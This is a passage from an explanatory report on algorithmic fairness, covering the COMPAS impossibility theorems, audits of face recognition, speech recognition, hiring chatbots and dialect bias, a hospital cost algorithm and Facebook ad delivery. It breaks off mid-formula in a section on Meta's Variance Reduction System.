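Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were arithmetically linked. Take a group of N defendants with base rate p. Of the pN who reoffend, the score flags a share of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, so there are pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

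FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

ProPublica's counts fit this identity, as any such counts must. The identity gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

Suppose Northpointe had built a score with a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.37 in both groups. The product of the last two factors would be 0.39/0.61 × 0.63 = 0.403 for both groups. Only the first factor would differ, because it depends on the base rate. The false positive rate would be 1.059 × 0.403, or about 43%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.403, or about 26%, for white defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain.

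Equalising the error rates instead would break predictive parity. With a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, 68% of flagged Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for scores that are probabilities, without any threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is that the scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend, and likewise for other scores. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders also have the same average score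 in both groups.

Algebra shows why these conflict. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y that of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts every person's outcome correctly and with certainty.

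The theorem therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This holds however the scores are produced, so experienced judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers both results with one general proof. It shows that the second theorem does not need full calibration, only that the average score miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups. It also adds an exception to Chouldechova's result for decisions with no true positives or no false positives, such as when a court flags only people who are certain to reoffend. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning,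 that can hold together with equal error rates. If a court adopted it, a given score might no longer mean the same risk in both groups.

### Which measure should count

The theorems don't establish which kind of equality a court should want, and researchers have since written extensively about that question. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Their argument for calibration is that without it, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

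Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If every flag adds the same penalty, the difference in average penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months for each flag, Black non-reoffenders would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders. The harm depends on how the score is used. If a flag led to help with housing or drug treatment instead, the higher false positive rate could benefit Black defendants.

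Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. A teacher might mark two classes by the same standard, and 80% of the Bs in each class might be correct. The first class has 20 papers that deserve an A. The teacher wrongly gives 2 of them a B, out of 10 Bs in total, so the false positive rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. The second class has only 10 papers that deserve an A. The teacher wrongly gives 4 of them a B, out of 20 Bs in total, so the rate is 4 in 10, or 40%. A student in the second class with an undeserved B can complain about the mistake, but being in the first class wouldn't have helped, because the teacher would have marked the paper the same way.

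Long adds that courts could equalise false positive rates only by using different thresholds. A judge would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. If a flag brought a cash grant instead of detention, equalising the rates would require Black defendants to score higher than white defendants to get the money. Long accepts different thresholds where mistakes do more harm to one group, and thinks wrongful detention may well do more harm to Black communities. But that argument concerns the harm of each error and would apply even if the base rates were equal.

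The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion. He used an imagined case about predicting coin tosses to argue that a system can be fair without meeting most statistical criteria of fairness. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this is true of some possible systems, but the argument does not cover most systems in use today.

Long's example shows that unequal false positive rates don't prove that a score is biased. As Long acknowledges, it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. The example assumes that everyone knows which papers deserved an A, but the equivalent in Broward County was a record of arrests, which is an imperfect measure of who reoffended.

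### Rearrest and reoffending

Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police patrols influence which ones do. Suppose, using invented detection rates, that 60% of each group in Broward County had reoffended, and that the police caught 86% of the Black reoffenders but only 66% of the white ones, regardless of their scores. The recorded base rates would be close to those that ProPublica found. But about 73% of flagged Black defendants would actually have reoffended, against 90% of flagged white defendants, and the false positive rates would be 39% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants. The company's defence would fail, because the same flag would mean a lower risk for a Black defendant. If the police had instead caught both groups at the same rate, the difference in arrests would reflect a difference in offending.

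Flores and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They attributed the difference in rearrest rates to the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but still judged the score by how well it predicted arrests.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods to separate the racial bias already in the COMPAS dataset from any that a model adds. They report that regression models of this general type make the bias worse. Other researchers, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues, had argued that imposing the usual definitions of fairness sacrifices some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond that accuracy at predicting arrests is the wrong measure of that sacrifice, because a fairness constraint may partly correct the distortion in arrest records. They argue that a constrained model could sometimes predict violent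 crime better than an unconstrained one. But they acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, which makes any such gain hard to verify.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court. COMPAS has a separate scale for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse.

### Judges and lay people

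Even a flawed score might improve on judges deciding alone. Comparing the two is difficult because courts can see what defendants do after release only if they release them. Jailed defendants may also differ from released ones with similar records, since the judge may have noticed something that is not in the records.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their co-authors addressed this problem in a 2018 study of bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to learn about those whom strict judges jailed. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mainly failure to appear, and found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people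 at every level of risk, instead of starting with the riskiest. They also gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

Those gains were theoretical and came from a purpose-built model, so they do not show what COMPAS would achieve in a courtroom. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use before trial. The score's recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh, with a higher false positive rate than the judges' own decisions.

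COMPAS was only slightly more accurate than people with no legal training. In 2018 Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to Lin and colleagues' *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). In ProPublica's sample, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a model using only age and the number of past arrests did about as well as COMPAS.

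But the test was easier for the human participants than a judge's task. They learned after each answer whether it was right, which judges seldom do, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, whereas a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026), several commentators still cite the test's result to argue that statistical risk instruments are no more accurate than lay people.

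### Recent evidence from the courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk scores in use still rely on conventional statistics and distinguish only moderately well between people who reoffend and people who don't. One review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, found that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender between 64% and 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Very few validation studies report how well a score is calibrated, so courts often lack evidence on the property on which defenders of COMPAS mainly based their case.

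Besides the problem of treating groups equally, scores for rare crimes can be wrong about most of the people they flag. In ProPublica's data on violent reoffending, 11% of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, and 80% of the flags from the COMPAS violence score were wrong. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of reoffending before the flag, p/(1 − p) for a base rate p, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. At a base rate of 11%, the likelihood ratio must be about 8 for half of the flags to be correct, but the violence score's ratio was 1.89. Recalibrating the score can make its stated probabilities more accurate, but it can't make the score better at separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders.

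Recent studies have found large differences among judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that small formulas can reproduce most of the decisions of the magistrates it studied, but that some magistrates treat similar defendants very differently. In a study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, judges who received its recommendations made about as many errors as those who did not.

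## Controlled tests of how models treat different groups

A court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A controlled test avoids this problem because the tester either knows the right answers or writes the inputs.

In a swap test, a researcher gives a model two inputs that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ consistently, the marker caused the difference. But a name can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity, so the model may be reacting to one of those instead. Researchers therefore use many names, and they repeat each comparison because chatbots often answer the same prompt differently.

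In a balanced test, the researcher runs one model on examples from each group and compares the error rates. This method suits faces and voices, where it is hard to change only the marker of group membership. The cause of a gap in error rates is harder to establish, though, because two people's photographs differ in many ways.

### Guessing gender from a face

The best-known balanced test is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). It examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so a product could score well on them overall while often misclassifying darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland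 and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker".

| Share of faces misclassified, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

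(The paper labels these figures as one minus the positive predictive value. They add up to its overall error rates only as the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong.)

Microsoft's product was right about 93.7% of all the faces but wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five, which the overall figure alone would have hidden. Testing by sex alone or by skin type alone would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its errors came from the combination of darker skin and being a woman.

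Portraits from some African parliaments had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. The companies had not disclosed their training data, and darker skin may correlate with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in it.

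All three companies soon released new versions. In a repeat of the test in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's product, which was not in the original test, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

*My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested Amazon's Rekognition, InsightFace and DeepFace, and found more errors for women rated unattractive than for women rated attractive. DeepFace had the largest gap. Silva and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, report that Google removed gender labels from its image-analysis service because appearance is a poor basis for inferring gender. They criticise Amazon and Face++ for saying too little about their training data. They also object that products offering only "male" and "female" have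 no correct answer for non-binary people, which better accuracy would not fix.

### Matching one face with another

Face recognition is a different task from guessing gender. In verification, software compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. In identification, it compares one image with a gallery of images, as when police search mugshots for a suspect. A false positive occurs when the software matches images of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person.

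*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The test used about 18 million images of more than 8 million people, including mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. NIST reported that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups, with much larger gaps in false positives than in false negatives. In verification, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no gap between Asian and white faces, which fits the theory that training data cause the gaps, although the test did not examine the training data. In identification, false positives were most common for African American women.

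The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology, viewed the results more favorably. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) stressed that error rates in verification were generally below 1%, and that six suppliers' identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives. These statements are compatible with NIST's, because rates of 0.005% and 0.5% are both below 1% but differ by a factor of 100. The result for the six suppliers matters more because it shows that large gaps are not inherent in the technology, though this doesn't help people whose bank or police force bought from a different supplier.

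NIST continues to test new algorithms. Its page *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that shows how each verification algorithm's false positive and false negative rates vary by age, sex and race. According to the page, false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin can therefore cause a gap that no change to the algorithm will fully remove.

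*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer test set that covers more tasks and more of the world, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured gave consent and described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, whereas many earlier test sets relied on guesses from photographs taken off the web. The researchers found many previously reported biases, and also found that models performed worse on older people. *FHIBE*, an article about the same project, adds that models tended to do better on people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task.

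Even this collection is small for studying combinations of traits. It divides people into 1,234 groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median group has nine images. A model with a 20% error rate on such a group would still get all nine images right about 13% of the time.

### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They chose 2,141 short clips from each group, matched on the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip, and compared the software's transcripts with those of human experts. Their measure was the word error rate,

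(words substituted + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken.

If someone speaks ten words and the software gets two wrong and leaves out one, the rate is 0.3.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, at 0.41. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the clips of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

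Speech recognisers usually combine a language model, which predicts likely sequences of words, with an acoustic model, which interprets sounds. Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, so either model could have caused the errors. The systems' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words that each group used. Koenecke and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better on average. The researchers then compared recordings of 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had both said. Error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high in most of the systems. The gap therefore came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the companies had trained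 them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for some of the gap. But error rates rose with the number of dialect features in a clip. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few such features, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento.

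*Careless Whisper* (2024) examined another kind of error in a later system, OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribed whole phrases that nobody had said. It tested Whisper on speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases, and more than a third of these phrases were harmful, for instance because they added violence. Invented phrases appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. The speakers and errors differ from those in the 2020 test, so comparing the two can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

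### Word associations

Early tests of language models measured which words a model treated as similar. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a test that scored each word by its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. Names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar model to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and the result was "homemaker". These tests reveal stereotypes in the text from which a model learned, but not whether the model would reject a woman who applied for a programming job, so researchers began testing models' decisions.

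### Swapping the name on a CV

Economists had tested human employers with name swaps for years. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. Researchers have since tested language models with the same kind of CV and found conflicting results.

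| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2024) | GPT-3.5 | Rank eight equally qualified CVs | Varied by job; Black names came top least often for a financial analyst post |
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Three embedding models | Match CVs to job descriptions | White names and male names |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Five chatbots, including GPT-4o | Score one CV at a time | Women; Black men scored lower |
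| Rozado (2025) | 22 chatbots | Choose between two CVs | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Decide whether to interview | Black candidates and women |

Part of the conflict may come from the kind of model tested. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of their statistical tests, and female names in only 11.1%. Developers train chatbots further to discourage discriminatory answers, which might shift their decisions in the opposite direction. The studies also differ in names, CVs and jobs, so they can't confirm this explanation.

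Bias can also depend on whether a model scores candidates separately or chooses between them. If a chatbot would give a woman's CV 80.1 points and a man's 80.0, the difference is trivial when it scores them separately, but it may pick the woman every time when it has to choose one. Rozado presented pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, then swapped the names between them so that neither sex had the better CVs overall. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but rated women only slightly higher when scoring each CV separately. They also tended to choose whichever candidate the prompt listed first, although the order had nothing to do with qualifications.

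Averaging scores by race alone can hide differences between men and women of the same race. If a model scored Black men lower and Black women higher by the same amount, a study that averaged over both sexes could miss the bias against Black men. An and colleagues generated about 361,000 CVs with random names and found that models gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. They estimated that these differences would change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

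Karvonen and Marks tested how the details in a hiring prompt affect bias in models' decisions. With a short prompt, instructions not to discriminate seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black candidates and women, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. A test with a short prompt can therefore miss bias that would appear with an employer's own prompt. The researchers then altered the models' internal calculations to suppress the signals for race and sex, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points.

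Two of these studies tested GPT-4o. Black men did worse than similar white men in one, while Black candidates did better in the other. Neither result shows that chatbots favour a particular race. An employer needs to test its own model with its own prompt and kind of decision, and to repeat the test when it changes models. Developers have already replaced most of the models in the table.

### Changing only the dialect

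Dialect is a subtler marker of a person's likely group than a name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … is", without mentioning race, and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list from psychologists' studies of racial stereotypes. They tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

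The dialect made negative adjectives such as "lazy" more likely. These associations were more negative than any about Black people that psychologists had recorded from Americans since such experiments began in the 1930s. But when the prompt mentioned Black people directly, the newer models produced mostly favourable adjectives, such as "intelligent".

The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imagined trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the imagined defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English.

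Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian and Indian English, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard dialects couldn't explain the results for African American English. Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. Training on human ratings made the open stereotypes more positive but left the hidden ones in place, so a developer who tested only for open prejudice would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

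The trial is the least realistic part of the experiment, since no court convicts people based on a tweet. The paired texts provide much stronger evidence, because they link the difference in output to the dialect.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 on speakers of German dialects. All the models they tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made less favourable decisions about them. But describing a person as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did, the opposite of the American pattern. Developers may have trained their models to avoid insulting Black Americans but not speakers of German dialects.

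### Dialects and smaller languages in 2026

Dialect can also stop a model from understanding its users. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports results from a common-sense test in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of the town of Cerkno. The model is given a short situation and chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects.

| Accuracy | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
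|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 did barely better than chance in the dialect. The chapter's remark that several models lost close to half their accuracy might make this result sound better than it is. GPT-5, a stronger model, had a smaller gap, with one error in 500 in the standard language and 57 in 500 in the dialect.

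Evidence on whole languages is more mixed. On a set of Arabic tests, a regional model from the company Arabic.ai averaged 0.86, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 0.81. But Arabic.ai helped develop the tests, and its lead was small. When users compared models across more than 20 Indian languages, those from the large American companies came first. Stanford HAI describes the two results as similar, although a regional model won the Arabic tests. The best model for speakers of smaller languages might be local or global, depending on the language.

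### Sparse reporting and trade-offs

Few published results compare leading models on fairness. Stanford HAI looked at the standard tests that developers had reported for seven prominent models. Almost all the models had results for general abilities such as mathematics and programming, but most results for safety, fairness and factual accuracy were missing. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those tests. Developers seldom reported results for BBQ, which includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. If a passage mentions a young man and an old man and asks which of them is forgetful, a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

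The developers also run internal tests, so a blank entry doesn't mean that a company ignored the subject. But outsiders can't compare results from tests that each company designs for itself. No single fairness score has caught on because a measure suited to hiring may be useless for medical diagnosis, but a company could still publish separate results for each use.

Improving a model's fairness may make it worse in other ways. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers on four collections of faces and tried to improve one property at a time. Training for fairness improved it only on the collection with the greatest demographic imbalance, and made the models less robust and harder to explain on all four. A privacy technique that adds random noise during training reduced fairness and, in some set-ups, cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage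 points. Exposing the models to more varied images had the fewest side effects.

The noise needed to hide any one person's data is small compared with the combined signal from 5,000 patients, but it can obscure the signal from 50. Wasif and colleagues (2025) found this effect in a simulation of hospitals training a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computation. These models were small and specialised, so the size of the trade-offs could be quite different in a large chatbot.

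### From a gap in a test to people harmed

A well-designed swap test can prove that a name or dialect changed a model's output. To work out how many people this would hurt, one also has to know how an organisation uses the output.

Suppose a model takes two points off every woman's CV, and that without the penalty the scores of 1,000 female applicants would be spread evenly from 50 to 100. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, the penalty reduces the number of these women it interviews from 400 to 360, so 10% of those who would have qualified lose an interview. If the cutoff is 95, the number falls from 100 to 60, and 40% lose an interview. An employer that reads every CV and uses the scores only to set the reading order might reject nobody because of the penalty. Recruiters may also follow a biased score or correct for it.

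The effect of unequal error rates in face recognition also depends on how the system is used. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million for one group and ten in a million for another. A phone that compares its owner's face with those of a few strangers a year will almost never unlock for the wrong person in either group. But if police search for a face among a million strangers from the same group, they will get an average of one false match for the first group and ten for the second. Whether any of those matches leads to an arrest depends on what the police do next, which a test on stored photographs can't measure.

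## Audits of systems in use

Finding out what a system does once an organisation starts using it requires an audit, a systematic examination of how the system affects the people whose cases it handles. What auditors can conclude depends mostly on how much access they have.

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. An outsider who sees only the model's outputs can show that it treats groups differently, and can swap names to show that the name made the difference, but can only guess why. An auditor with the employer's records can compare scores with later outcomes and count the errors, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. An auditor who also knows the model's features and training target can often trace the errors to a design choice, then retrain the model to check whether a different choice would remove them. Auditors rarely get that much access to a commercial product.

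### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known exception is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

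At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

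The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost for the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing only average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

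All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and worse treatment by them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

To measure how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated removing it. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be exchanged were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could run its programme this way, because the simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have. It also exchanged only white patients for Black ones, so it never let in sick white patients from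 below the threshold.

Retraining gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own records, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
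| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the choice of target depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness.

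Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The study's main weakness is that it covered a single hospital. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The bias therefore extended beyond one hospital, although the national figures came from the manufacturer's own data and used one measure of bias. The new target was still experimental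 when the paper came out. The paper's figure of 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this type, not for this product alone.

### Who saw the job advertisements

Researchers who studied advertising on Facebook had much less to work with. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience actually see the advertisement. It holds an automatic auction whenever it has a space to fill. As Meta, Facebook's owner, has described the auction, each advertisement's value is

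bid × predicted chance that the user responds + a score for the advertisement's quality.

Suppose a timber company and a supermarket each bid $10 per click for job advertisements with the same quality score. If the model predicts that a man will click on the timber ad 2% of the time and the supermarket ad 1% of the time, showing him the timber ad has an expected value of 20 cents, against 10 cents for the supermarket ad, so he sees the timber ad. If the model predicts the reverse for a woman, she sees the supermarket ad, even though neither company asked to target by gender.

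Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by sex or race in practice by buying more than $8,500 of advertisements as ordinary advertisers. Facebook told them the sex and region of the people who saw each advertisement, but not their race. To infer race from region, they used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences in which the Black and white voters lived in different regions. For housing advertisements, they repeated the tests with the regions swapped in case local tastes explained the results.

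"Discrimination through Optimization" (2019) tested Facebook's ad delivery by running advertisements for eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. All of them targeted the same audience at the same time with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for housing advertisements varied from about 51% to 72% Black. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because every advertisement faced the same competition.

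One experiment showed that the skew didn't depend on users' reactions. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the invisible pictures to about the same mix of men and women as the visible ones. When the audience was all US users, about 60% of the people shown the masculine pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones. Facebook was apparently classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested.

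A campaign's budget also affected who saw its ads. With identical content, the audience was more than 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% men for the most expensive, which fits earlier evidence that advertisers compete harder for women's attention. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men without intending to.

Ali and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only their own advertisements, so they couldn't say how advertisements for lumber jobs in general reach people, or which element of an advertisement caused the skew. They also couldn't find out whether anyone missed a job as a result.

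### What Meta changed

In an earlier settlement, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age or sex, but the agreement did not address how Facebook's own system chose who saw them. In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US government alleged that its delivery of housing advertisements broke the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. The more important term required Meta to build a new delivery system, under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

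The Variance Reduction System compares the mix of people who could have seen an advertisement with the mix of those to whom Meta showed it. Its measure is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

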